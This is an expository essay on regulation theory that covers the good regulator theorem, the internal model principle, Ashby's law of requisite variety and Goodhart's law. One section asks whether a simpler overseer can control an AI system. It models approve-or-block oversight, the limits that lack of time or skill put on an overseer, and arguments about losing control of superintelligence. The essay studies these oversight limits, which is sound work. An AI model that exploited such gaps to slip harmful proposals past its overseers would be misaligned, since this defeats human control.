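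In the proof, the system is in one of several states, S, which occur with fixed probabilities. For each state, the regulator produces a response, R, which it may pick at random. The state and response together determine the outcome, Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy H(Z).

All the responses an optimal regulator gives to any one state must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could shift some probability towards the response whose outcome is already more common overall. This would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. We can therefore keep one response for each state and drop the rest without changing any outcome, which makes the response a function of the state.

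Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that the simplest regulator that minimises entropy acts as a function of the system's state. They call that function a model of the system.

A regulator can count as a model even if it contains no information about the disturbance. In the arithmetic game with a reset, a regulator that resets every time is optimal, because the outcome is always 5, and it could hardly be simpler. It counts as a model because its response, though constant, is still a function of the disturbance. The word "model" seems reasonable for the house with four heating settings, where anyone who knows the setting knows the weather.

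Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models*, citing a 2021 post by John Wentworth. They do not accept that a deterministic way of choosing actions is meaningful evidence of a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) cite Wentworth and an earlier post by John Baez, and add that the theorem does not cover every good regulator. A household with two identical boilers could toss a coin each morning to decide which to use. The house would be just as warm, but the choice of boiler would not be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases but dismiss them as "unnecessarily complex".

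These criticisms are right, and the paper has other gaps. Conant and Ashby state in their abstract that the regulator will be isomorphic to the system, which would normally mean a one-to-one correspondence, but their proof allows many states to share one response. The proof also lets the response depend on the state in any way, as if the regulator could always observe the state perfectly. It does not involve prediction, memory or learning, which are the usual reasons for wanting a model. Conant and Ashby nevertheless conclude that the brain must work by forming models of its environment, when they have proved only that randomness never helps a regulator to minimise entropy. Touchette and Lloyd prove that for blind regulators, too, no random mixture of actions does better than the best single action.

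### The internal model principle

Control engineering has a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Ruffini (2025) summarises its conditions in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. The system and the source of the disturbance are both linear, and the regulator removes the error completely in the long run, even if the system's characteristics differ slightly from what the designer expected. Under these conditions, the regulator must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

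Suppose a house loses 1 degree an hour through its walls, and the heating adds half a degree an hour for every degree the room is below 20 °C. The room settles at 18 °C, where the heating balances the loss. The 2-degree error persists because the heating would be off at 20 °C.

The regulator can also keep a running total that grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm, and add heat in proportion to this total. With suitable settings, the room settles at exactly 20 °C, because the total stops changing only at that temperature. The heat added from the total then equals the loss, 1 degree an hour. When there is no error, the total stays constant, and so does the heat loss. In this sense the total is a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. To cancel a loss that rises and falls over 24 hours, the regulator would need an internal oscillation with the same period.

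The regulator would not need the running total if somebody programmed it to add exactly 1 degree an hour. But this would fail as soon as the loss changed to 1.2 degrees or the boiler delivered slightly less heat than expected. The regulator needs an internal model because it must cope with such changes, a requirement that Conant and Ashby's theorem does not include.

The principle is a theorem for linear systems. Ruffini notes that comparable results for nonlinear systems hold only under extra conditions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine an abstract version that does not depend on linearity. This version assumes that the environment runs by itself, unaffected by the regulator, and that the regulator eventually brings the system into its target states from every starting point and keeps it there. They find one of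 its other assumptions hard to motivate.

Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a simplified copy that evolves in step with the original. The running total fits this definition, so a model can be as simple as a single number. They also show that an observer can interpret such a regulator as holding limited beliefs about the environment. These beliefs change over time as the environment does, but no particular observation alters them.

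### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied agents that, unlike a thermostat, can pursue many different goals. They concluded that anyone who could watch such an agent's choices closely enough could work out how its environment behaves.

The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability. The agent can see the current state, and it can reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent achieves every goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, so δ is zero for a perfect agent. They then prove that the agent's choices determine every transition probability P to within

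√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent carefully designed choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent pulls the lever ten times and can succeed either by opening the door at most r times or by opening it more than r times. Its actions reveal which goal it is pursuing. A perfect agent chooses "more than r" for every r up to 6 and switches to "at most r" at 7, because the probability of six or fewer openings is only 0.35, and the probability of seven or fewer is 0.62. The switch at 7 out of 10 shows that the door's probability of opening on each pull is near 0.7, and more pulls would give a finer estimate.

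For an event with a probability of 0.5, the estimate's margin of error is 0.1 if the agent is perfect and can handle 51 sub-goals. The margin rises to 0.14 if the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the perfect agent's margin is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem does not rule out that the agent treats the event as impossible.

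An agent whose goals all concern only the next state needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If one lever works 90% of the time and another works 20% of the time, it pulls the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 30% and 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices give no useful bounds on any of the probabilities.

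The result also has little bearing on a design with a single fixed goal. The proof compares the agent's choices between goals, so it requires success across a whole family of them. A regulator that only has to hold a room at 20 °C never faces these choices.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. This makes the result more plausible for imperfect agents, although the environment was tiny. The theorem covers only environments the agent can fully observe. It shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not whether the agent uses it to plan.

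### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues redefine "model" to prove a theorem that covers every good regulator. They treat the regulator and its environment as two deterministic machines that influence each other step by step, and specify a set of good states. The regulator is good if there is a group of good combined states that the two machines never leave once inside.

An observer can then read each internal state of the regulator as a belief about the environment. Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C, in a room whose temperature rises or falls by up to half a degree per step. In normal running, the room is between 18.5 and 21 °C whenever the heating is on, and between 19 and 21.5 °C whenever it is off. The observer can therefore interpret each state as the belief that the temperature is in the corresponding range. Each new reading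 puts the thermostat in a state whose belief is consistent with both the old belief and the reading. Virgo and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists for every good regulator in their sense.

Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which keeps a door open and has only one internal state. It qualifies as a good regulator, and an observer can credit it with a single unchanging belief, that the door is in one of the states in which it stays open. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and conclude that a designer need not start by building a model, contrary to what Conant and Ashby thought. A detective's beliefs depend on each new clue, so the corresponding model would be substantial. The theorem does not distinguish the two cases, and Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure the difference.

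Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs. The complexity of an output is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A regulator is good if the world's output is less complex with the regulator on than off, and Δ is the difference in bits. The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program allows a shorter description of the world's program. The number of bits saved, M, measures the information the two programs share.

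Ruffini also assumes that each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior probability. Given the output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is then at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). If the regulator simplifies the output by 20 bits (Δ) but shares only 5 bits with the world (M), the factor is 2^−15, or about 1 in 33,000. He concludes that a large Δ makes a regulator with little information about its world very unlikely.

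This seems too strong. Part of the penalty does not depend on the regulator. It arises because a world with complicated output must itself be complicated, and the proof assumes that any particular complicated world has a low probability. But an engineer usually knows which world the regulator is in. If that world has an off switch, the same preference for short programs would favour a regulator that just presses it, even though such a regulator shares almost no information with the world. The theorem is also hard to apply, because no algorithm can compute the complexity of every string, so anyone who uses it has to rely on estimates from data compression.

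### Low entropy and good outcomes

By the entropy criterion, a house that stays at 5 °C all winter is better regulated than one that is equally often at 19, 20 and 21 °C. The first house's temperature has zero entropy, while the second's has 1.58 bits.

None of the results on sensing depends on which state the owner wants. For the switch with a fair bit, Touchette and Lloyd's calculation counts a sensor that is wrong every time as perfect. With that sensor, a regulator meant to keep the switch at 0 leaves every 1 alone and flips every 0, so the switch always ends at 1. The regulator removes the full bit of entropy but fails every time. Similarly, keeping Leighton and colleagues' noisy bit at 1 for 90% of the time takes exactly as much information as keeping it at 0 for 90% of the time. The formula gives 2.54 bits per unit of time for both.

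Conant and Ashby's paper first defines a good regulator as one that keeps the outcome inside a set of good events, G. In their example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, G contains the outcomes in which the shot hits the bird. They then replace this definition with minimal entropy, which leaves out the goal. They remark that low entropy and small errors tend to go together when the outcome is a number, though a mathematician can devise exceptions. But exceptions are easy to find. A hunter whose crooked sight makes him miss every bird by exactly one metre to the left has an outcome with zero entropy.

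Tight control still requires low entropy. If a regulator always keeps the outcome within a target set of w states, the entropy of the outcome cannot exceed log₂ w, so when the target is small, the limits on sensing apply. This is why Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, but note that control "requires more than limiting its entropy". The limits depend on how tightly the regulator has to hold the outcome, and they are the same for good and bad targets of the same size.

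Other approaches keep the goal in the calculation. Virgo and colleagues retain a set of good states, which the observer chooses. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) defines success by a task in which the regulator faces one of two equally likely challenges. Without information about which one it faces, it can succeed only half the time. To succeed nine times in ten, it needs at least 0.53 bits of that information. It needs none if a single response meets both challenges, just as a reset removes the need to sense the switch.

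Cost functions are another option. Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to convex costs, in work that *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) mentions in its review of the field. One such cost is the squared distance from 20 °C, which averages 225 for the frozen house and 0.67 for the one that varies between 19 and 21. This ranks the two houses correctly, provided that the formula uses the temperature of the rooms and not the reading of a thermostat with a lamp under it.

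## Whether a simpler overseer can control a more complex system

Several writers use Ashby's law to argue that an overseer simpler than the system it oversees must fail, because a regulator with less variety (fewer possible states) than the thing it regulates cannot control it. A manager has fewer possible states than the whole firm, and a government has fewer than the society it governs. The people who supervise an AI system may also be slower and less capable than the system.

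### Who makes the argument

Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, uses the popular form of the law. In his example, a robot that installs four types of screw has to distinguish four situations and act on each. If its owner introduces two new types, it has to handle six. Gershenson credits the management theorist Stafford Beer with applying the law to organisations, which Beer believed need enough variety to be viable.

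In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Xinrun Wang and colleagues state as a theorem that complete control of a system E by a regulator R requires V(R) ≥ V(E), where V is variety. For AI agents, they also require the outputs and the internal states each to be at least as varied as the environment. An agent with many tools will still fail if it cannot represent the differences between the situations in which to use them.

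Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Requisite variety is one of their four conditions for control, along with the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough agreement between the goals of the system's parts. By this definition, people could keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems around them.

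Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, draws the strongest conclusion, that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a program that only plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. One of the arguments he collects is that a superintelligence would by definition be smarter than us, so we could not understand or control it. This is an argument from requisite variety only if greater intelligence also means more disturbances that need different responses. He also quotes Werkhoven and colleagues, who argue, closer to Ashby, that nobody can tell a machine what to do in a complex, unpredictable environment because there are too many combinations of states and actions.

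### Which variety matters

In Wang and colleagues' theorem, E is the controlled system, whereas Ashby's law counts disturbances. The number of states a system has can be very different from the number of disturbances it faces. A thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off controls the temperature of a room, although the air in the room has an enormous number of possible molecular arrangements. The thermostat lacks the variety for "complete control" because it doesn't determine the position of every molecule, but the owner only wants the room to be warm.

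Ashby argues that the main difficulty in regulating a system is usually the variety of the disturbances, and that size by itself is irrelevant. Large systems tend to produce more varied disturbances because each part may start in an unknown state or let in influences from outside.

The condition V(R) ≥ V(E) holds if E includes only the states that need different responses, which is how Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam count. But someone must first identify those states.

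### An overseer who can only approve or block

Suppose an AI system, or a firm's staff, can make any of 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are harmless and 100 harmful. The overseer can approve a proposal or block it, and blocking is always safe:

| Proposal | Approve | Block |
|---|---|---|
| 900 harmless | Useful work | No work, no harm |
| 100 harmful | Harm | No work, no harm |

An overseer who cares only whether harm occurs can prevent it by blocking every proposal unread. The condition V(R) ≥ V(E) would rule this out, because the proposals have a variety of about 10 bits and the overseer's responses only 1 bit. If Ashby's premise held, at least 500 different outcomes would remain. The premise fails here because blocking, like the reset in the arithmetic game, produces the same outcome whatever the proposal.

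Such an overseer gets no useful work from the system. Two responses are still enough to get the work without the harm, but the overseer now has to tell harmless proposals from harmful ones. If all 1,000 proposals are equally likely, this takes an average of 0.47 bits of information per proposal, far less than the 10 bits needed to identify the exact proposal.

These figures measure how much the overseer has to find out, but not how hard that is. Whether a 600-digit number is prime is a single bit, yet nobody can tell by looking at it. Similarly, whether a proposal of 10,000 lines of code is harmful may depend on one line. Yampolskiy may be right that people could not control a superintelligence, but in a case like this the reason would be that they could not sort its proposals correctly. Ashby's law does not determine how difficult the sorting is.

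Chin and colleagues count more than raw power towards requisite variety. They also ask how often a system can intervene and whether its decisions make use of the power it has. We can therefore separate a regulator's intrinsic variety, meaning the responses open to it, from its effective variety, meaning how far its actual responses depend on the disturbance. Four overseers with the same two responses, and so the same intrinsic variety of 1 bit, can differ widely in effective variety:

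| Overseer | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals blocked | Effective variety in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Misses 20% of harmful proposals and blocks 5% of harmless ones | 20 | 45 | 0.21 |
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The last column shows the mutual information between the overseer's response and whether the proposal is harmful. The last two overseers both score zero, but only one of them lets harmful proposals through.

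Lack of time also reduces effective variety. Suppose all 1,000 proposals arrive in one day and the overseer can check only 50, chosen at random. Blocking the other 950 would prevent all harm but also block about 855 harmless proposals, whereas approving them would let through about 95 harmful ones.

### When blocking is not safe

Now suppose that the proposals are drug doses for patients in intensive care, who may have any of 1,000 conditions. Withholding the drug can also kill, so an overseer who rejects a dose has to supply the right one. The number of doses the overseer needs depends on how many conditions a single dose can suit:

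| Most conditions that one dose suits | Fewest doses needed | Variety in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 200 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

In the last row, every condition needs its own dose, so the popular form of Ashby's law is correct there. An overseer with two doses would give the right dose for only two of the 1,000 conditions.

An overseer with two responses may still succeed by using them repeatedly. Ashby describes selection by veto, in which one part of a machine rejects each state that another part produces until an acceptable one appears. The overseer could likewise keep rejecting doses, provided that the patient can wait, the right dose eventually comes up and the overseer recognises it.

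A much faster method is to rule out half of the possibilities at each step. Ashby imagines a search for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. A machine that tested a million atoms a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. A machine that could tell each second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one would finish in just over four minutes. But this requires a test that works on whole groups of atoms, and such a test may not exist.

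Ashby thinks such grouping is possible when a system has parts that work separately. A machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, has about 10⁷⁰ settings. If each input affects only its own part, and the overseer can see when that part is working properly, 1,250 trials are enough to set the whole machine. If every input affected every part, the overseer might have to try all 10⁷⁰. One system can therefore be much harder to control than another with the same number of states.

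### Constraints and amplification

Ashby regards the law as an absolute limit on a regulator whose capacity is fixed. An economist in this position may have to decide which aspects of the economy to control and which to neglect. But Ashby also describes ways in which apparently impossible regulation can become possible. The regulator can accept a wider range of outcomes, which he calls a "somewhat trivial solution", or somebody can increase its capacity. Otherwise, the only hope is to discover that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to, which he calls a constraint. For example, ten factories, each either on strike or at work, have 1,024 possible combinations of states, but only two occur if one union always calls all ten out together.

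Ashby examines the constraint of repetition most closely. Suppose a water bath is disturbed 400 times a year, each time by a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances, a variety of 634 bits, and full regulation requires at least as much variety in the year's sequence of responses. However, a machine with one correct response for each kind of disturbance produces the right sequence every time. There are only 27 ways to assign three responses to three disturbances, so the designer has to supply only 4.75 bits, once. The rest of the variety in the machine's responses comes from the disturbances it senses.

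A regulator can build another regulator with a greater capacity than its own. Ashby calls this amplification, but he explains that the regulator doing the building draws on another source, as a crane driver draws on the energy in coal. Together, the sources must still supply all the selection that the task requires. For example, choosing one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits of selection, so somebody who has made a 2-bit choice and then a 3-bit choice still needs another 0.7 bits.

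Amplification answers part of Werkhoven and colleagues' objection, since a designer does not have to give an instruction for every situation if a short rule covers them all. Not every case has such a rule. An overseer building a machine to sort the 1,000 proposals has to choose a verdict on each, which takes up to 1,000 bits if the harmful ones follow no pattern. If a proposal is harmful exactly when its cost exceeds some limit, and no two cost the same, there are only 1,001 distinct places to put the limit, so the overseer needs about 10 bits.

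The new regulator also has to pursue the right goal. Ashby mentions in passing that its goal will differ from that of the regulator that built it, because the builder aims to produce a working regulator and the new regulator aims to control something else. Greater capacity does not ensure that the new regulator's goal is the one the builder wanted, so Chin and colleagues treat agreement between goals as a separate condition.

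### Variety at several scales

In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's multi-scale version of Ashby's law, the scale of an action is the number of components that act together. They pair each component of a system with the part of the environment it has to respond to. The system matches its environment if each component's state is enough to identify the state of its part of the environment. They prove that a system can match its environment only if it has at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale.

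They measure complexity by dividing the system into more and more parts. Let S(n) be the sum of the entropies of the parts when there are n of them. The complexity at scale n is then

C(n) = S(n) − S(n − 1), with S(0) = 0.

At scale 1 this is the entropy of the whole system. For a system with two components, the complexity at scale 2 is the mutual information between them. In their example of the two rooms, suppose each thermostat is on half the time:

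| Thermostats | Complexity at scale 1 | Complexity at scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always switch together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Switch independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The same figures apply to rooms that always need heat at the same time and to rooms whose needs are independent. Thermostats that always switch together cannot serve rooms with independent needs, because they have 1 bit at scale 1 and the rooms have 2. Thermostats that switch independently cannot serve rooms that always need heat together, because they have 0 bits at scale 2 and the rooms have 1. Comparing only total variety would not reveal the second failure, because these thermostats have more of it than the rooms.

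Both rows of the table add up to 2 bits. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that the complexities at all scales add up to the total of the components' separate entropies. So if the components' individual behaviour stays the same, more coordination at large scales means less variety at small ones.

Another of their examples is a hierarchy of seven people. We can suppose each person's behaviour has a complexity of 3 bits. If everyone copies the leader, the group has 3 bits at every scale up to seven. If everyone acts independently, it has 21 bits at scale 1 and none at larger scales. This supports one version of the argument about firms. A firm whose staff all copy a leader with eight possible behaviours can respond in only eight ways, however many people it employs. But a leader with eight possible orders might still control a firm whose staff make their own decisions, because the leader may care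 about only a few outcomes.

Like Ashby's original law, the multi-scale law can show that a system is bound to fail, but not that it will succeed. It also doesn't depend on what causes the parts of a system to act together. Two unconnected thermostats, for example, will switch together if their rooms happen to get cold at the same times.

*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives another reason to consider scale. A system can deflect small impacts, such as raindrops, without a specific response, but it must respond to large ones. The paper says Ashby's law does not make this distinction, but deflecting rain is a form of buffering, which Ashby's extended theorem covers.

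### Applications and analogies

The theorem applies to Gershenson's robot if each type of screw must be installed in its own way. The disturbances are the types of screw, the responses are the ways of installing them, and the only acceptable outcome is a properly fitted screw.

Gershenson's broader "law of requisite complexity", that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls, does not follow from Ashby's theorem. He defines complexity as the product of disorder and order, so it is highest when the two are balanced. A heater that uses its four settings equally often has the greatest possible variety but zero complexity on this measure. He and his colleagues studied traffic lights that adjust to the traffic, and found that the lights were furthest from the theoretical optimum at the traffic densities where they were less complex than the traffic. This is evidence of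 an empirical regularity in one kind of system, which would need to be tested in others.

Wang and colleagues' theorem is correct if every state of the controlled system needs its own response, but they do not state this assumption. They also do not count the situations an AI agent faces or identify which of them need different responses, so the theorem still applies to agents only by analogy. Beer's claim about organisations is also an analogy until somebody makes such a count for a particular firm.

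*Special Operations Forces* (Norman and Bar-Yam, 2016) applies the multi-scale law to armies. Norman and Bar-Yam compare special forces to the immune system, whose cells act separately on small and varied threats, and conventional forces to the nerves and muscles, which act together on a large scale. They say "mathematical and physical necessity" motivates their theory. The trade-off between coordination and variety is provable, but they do not count the threats or responses in any military operation. Their conclusion that special forces need local autonomy may be good advice, but it rests on the comparison with the body and on military judgement.

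Yampolskiy's conclusion would also need support beyond Ashby's law. To derive it from the law, he would have to show that a superintelligence creates more situations needing different responses than people could handle, even with the help of machines they had built. If people could use a safe default such as blocking, he would instead have to show that they could not tell safe proposals from harmful ones, which the law cannot settle.

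## When people respond to being measured

In Ashby's game, D chooses a disturbance and R then responds. When a central bank or a ministry announces how it will use a measure, the order reverses, and the people affected decide what to do after they know the rule. Goodhart was thinking of such a case when he made his remark in 1975.

### British money in the 1970s

Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England were estimating demand-for-money functions, which are equations for how much money people and firms want to hold, given their incomes and interest rates. If such an equation is reliable, a central bank can use it to infer spending from the stock of money, or to work out which interest rate would bring the stock to a desired level. Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett worked on the subject in *The importance of money* (1970). As Hacche recounts in *The demand for money in the United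 Kingdom* (1974), another Bank economist concluded that equations of this type were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

In September 1971 the authorities introduced Competition and Credit Control, a reform that ended ceilings on bank lending and left banks freer to compete for deposits. The equations "failed to forecast at all accurately" in the following years, according to *A transactions demand for money*, a 1978 Bank article. Economists took this to mean that a stable relation had broken down.

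Suppose people and firms keep £25 in the bank for every £100 they spend in a year. Banks then start paying more interest on large deposits, and firms move £5 of savings from government bills into these deposits. The stock of money is now £30, which by the old ratio implies spending of £120, but spending is still £100.

The relation can also fail in the other direction. Goodhart and Lewis recall in *Michael John Artis* that Artis, an economist, suggested in the early 1960s that tighter monetary policy had caused lenders outside the banking system to grow. If a government restricts bank lending and borrowers go to hire-purchase companies instead, the stock of money falls but spending may not.

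The British episode is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than its fame suggests. The reform gave the authorities more reason to rely on the equations, but it also changed how banks behaved, so we cannot tell how much of the equations' failure came from using them for control. The equations may also have left out something that mattered little before 1971, such as the interest banks paid on large deposits. The case also doesn't fit Strathern's sentence well, because Britain published no target for money growth until 1976.

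Some people doubted money as a guide long before the equations failed. *The 1981 Budget*, a chapter on later British policy, quotes the official Radcliffe Report of 1959, which concluded that the supply of money "is not by itself a reliable policy measure". The chapter criticises the Thatcher government for targeting the wrong aggregate, meaning the wrong definition of money. This differs from Goodhart's diagnosis, since a badly chosen measure can mislead even if nobody changes their behaviour.

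### The Lucas critique and Campbell's law

The American economist Robert Lucas gave the problem a general form in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists estimate how people have behaved and use the estimates to predict the effects of a new policy. But people's past behaviour followed decision rules that suited the old policy. When the policy changes, people have reason to change their rules. If they do, coefficients that the economists treated as constant change too.

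Suppose households spend 90p of each extra pound if they expect to receive it every year, but only 10p if they expect it once. If all past tax cuts were permanent, the data will show households spending 90p in the pound. A government that relies on this figure and sends out a single payment of £100 will expect £90 of extra spending and get £10. The households' preferences have not changed, but the 90p figure described only their response to permanent cuts.

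*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who writes that any change in policy makes earlier observations "useless" without a structural model. Such a model describes people's preferences, technology and information, so a researcher can use it to work out how people would respond to the new policy. "Useless" is too strong, since the 90p figure would still be right for another permanent tax cut.

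Lucas's argument, like Goodhart's longer explanation of his remark, doesn't imply that a relation will collapse. For example, if a government had mixed permanent and one-off tax cuts in the past and then made only permanent ones, spending would respond more strongly than expected from the old data.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law about social statistics, which Manheim and Garrabrant think may have come before Goodhart's. Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. He added that the indicator will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This second claim goes further than Goodhart or Strathern because it implies that using the indicator harms the goal itself, as when a school replaces lessons with past papers.

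### Correlates and opponents

The causal form of Goodhart's law does not require an opponent. It occurs when an optimiser acts on something that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, like somebody pushing up a barometer's needle to get better weather. Money may be partly an example. People hold more money because they spend more, so reducing the money they hold may do little to reduce their spending.

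Sometimes the goal affects the proxy through an intermediate step. Suppose pupils who understand algebra complete more of their homework, and their marks depend on how much they complete. If the school hands out the answers, every pupil will complete the homework and get high marks, but the marks will no longer depend on understanding.

The causal mechanism can operate without any people apart from the optimiser. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, somebody uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If there are enough windmills, they change the wind, and the model stops being accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the optimiser understands the original relationships perfectly.

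In the adversarial mechanism, another agent breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In the best-known story about it, British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to kill them for the reward, and the number of cobras rose. Manheim and Garrabrant doubt that this happened, but the story illustrates the mechanism, because the officials wanted fewer live cobras and paid for dead ones, which people could also produce by breeding.

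An opponent can exploit a measure even without changing any of its values. Suppose a ministry funds the road scheme with the highest estimated benefit. A contractor cannot alter the estimates, but it can choose which schemes to propose, so it proposes profitable ones whose benefits happen to be overestimated. When the ministry picks the highest estimate, it also selects for the contractor's profit.

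Official fuel-consumption ratings for cars provide better evidence of gaming than the cobra story. In *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, Reynaert and Sallee (2016) found that gaming of these ratings rose sharply after aggressive policy reforms. They also showed theoretically that gaming can benefit car buyers, even if the ratings mislead them, because it reduces manufacturers' costs and therefore prices. The damage to a measure is thus a poor guide to who gains or loses. However, cheaper cars do not serve the policy's aim of reducing carbon emissions.

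### A model of gaming

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) proves that when agents differ in their ability to game a measure, higher stakes make the measure more informative about that ability and less informative about what the agents would have done with nothing at stake.

Let q be an agent's quality and g the amount of gaming, so that the measure is x = q + g. Each extra point on the measure earns a reward of b, the reward slope. Gaming costs the agent g²/(2c), where c is the agent's gaming ability. One more unit of gaming therefore earns b and costs g/c, and the agent stops when the two are equal, at g = bc. The measure becomes

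x = q + bc.

Suppose that q and c each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The variance of x is then 1 + b², and its covariance with q is 1, so the squared correlation between measure and quality is 1/(1 + b²). If the average gaming ability is 3, for example, the results are:

| Reward slope b | Average gaming | Squared correlation with quality | Squared correlation with gaming ability |
|---|---|---|---|
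| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The third column falls because agents differ in their gaming ability, not because they game. Suppose two websites want a high search ranking. One has a quality of 10 and a gaming ability of 1, and the other has a quality of 9 and a gaming ability of 3. They score 10 and 9 with no reward, but 11 and 12 with b = 1, so the worse site comes first. If both had a gaming ability of 3, they would score 13 and 12. The gap would still equal the difference in quality, and anyone who knew the ability could subtract 3 to recover each site's quality.

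Even when everyone is equally able to game a measure, gaming can hide real differences if the measure has a maximum score. If the maximum is 100 and gaming adds 20 points, schools that would have scored 85 and 95 both get 100. Frankel and Kartik mention a limited range of actions as a separate source of information loss in their 2020 slides. Such a limit may explain Strathern's example of the upper-second-class degree better than differences in gaming ability do.

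It also matters whether good agents are good at gaming. If ρ is the correlation between quality and gaming ability, the squared correlation between measure and quality at b = 1 is (1 + ρ)/2. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik suggest that ρ is probably positive for school tests, because richer families can pay for both good schooling and test preparation. If ρ = 0.8, the squared correlation is 0.9. They think ρ could be negative for online reviews, since sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. If ρ = −0.5, the squared correlation is 0.25. At that value of ρ, if b rises above 2, products with higher ratings are worse on average.

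Suppose the designer of a search engine sets each site's ranking score to b times its measure plus a constant, and chooses b so that the score matches the site's quality as closely as possible. Before any site games the measure, the best slope b is 1. Once the sites respond to that slope, the best fit to the new data is 1/(1 + b²) = 0.5. The sites then game the measure less, so the next fit gives 0.8, and the next two give 0.61 and 0.73. The slope settles at about 0.68, where the average squared error is 0.32, compared with 1 if the designer ignored the measure.

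Frankel and Kartik prove that the designer can do better by choosing a flatter rule than the one that repeated fitting produces. In this example the best slope is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Reducing b slightly from 0.68 barely changes how well the rule fits the existing data, but it reduces gaming and makes the data more informative.

The designer has to resist raising the slope above 0.59, even though the sites' behaviour at 0.59 produces data for which the best slope is 0.74. This may be impossible in a competitive market, where a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to banks that used them fully. The advice also assumes that gaming ability is worthless to the designer. A university that values the ability to prepare for a test might want a steeper rule.

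### Correcting for gaming in advance

Hennessy and Goodhart consider a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated historical data and publishes it. People in the next cohort want high predictions, such as high credit scores, and can change their reported characteristics at a known cost. Their true characteristics predict the outcome just as well as before.

If changing a characteristic by an amount a costs (k/2)a², a person facing a coefficient w will change it by w/k, which raises the prediction by w²/k. With two characteristics, coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, and k = 2, everybody's prediction is too high by (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.5. Hennessy and Goodhart call this error Goodhart bias.

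Machine-learning methods often limit the size of coefficients to avoid fitting noise. Ridge regression limits the sum of their squares, and Lasso the sum of their absolute values. Hennessy and Goodhart prove that Goodhart bias is proportional to the Ridge limit when costs are quadratic, as in the example, and to the Lasso limit when costs become extremely steep. Tighter limits therefore reduce both the bias and the fitting of noise.

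The statistician can also remove the bias completely. In the example, subtracting 0.5 from every prediction is enough, because everybody games by the same amount. If costs depend instead on the percentage change, people with larger true values add more, and the coefficients have to shrink. Suppose the original coefficient is 0.75 and people respond to a published coefficient of 0.5 by inflating the characteristic by 50%. Then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the published formula gives the same prediction as the original would have without gaming. For some costs and negative coefficients, no such correction exists.

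Hennessy and Goodhart also propose a general procedure. For each candidate formula, the statistician calculates how people would respond and adjusts the historical data to match, then keeps the formula that fits best. This puts the Lucas critique into practice, since the statistician predicts people's new behaviour instead of assuming the old behaviour will continue.

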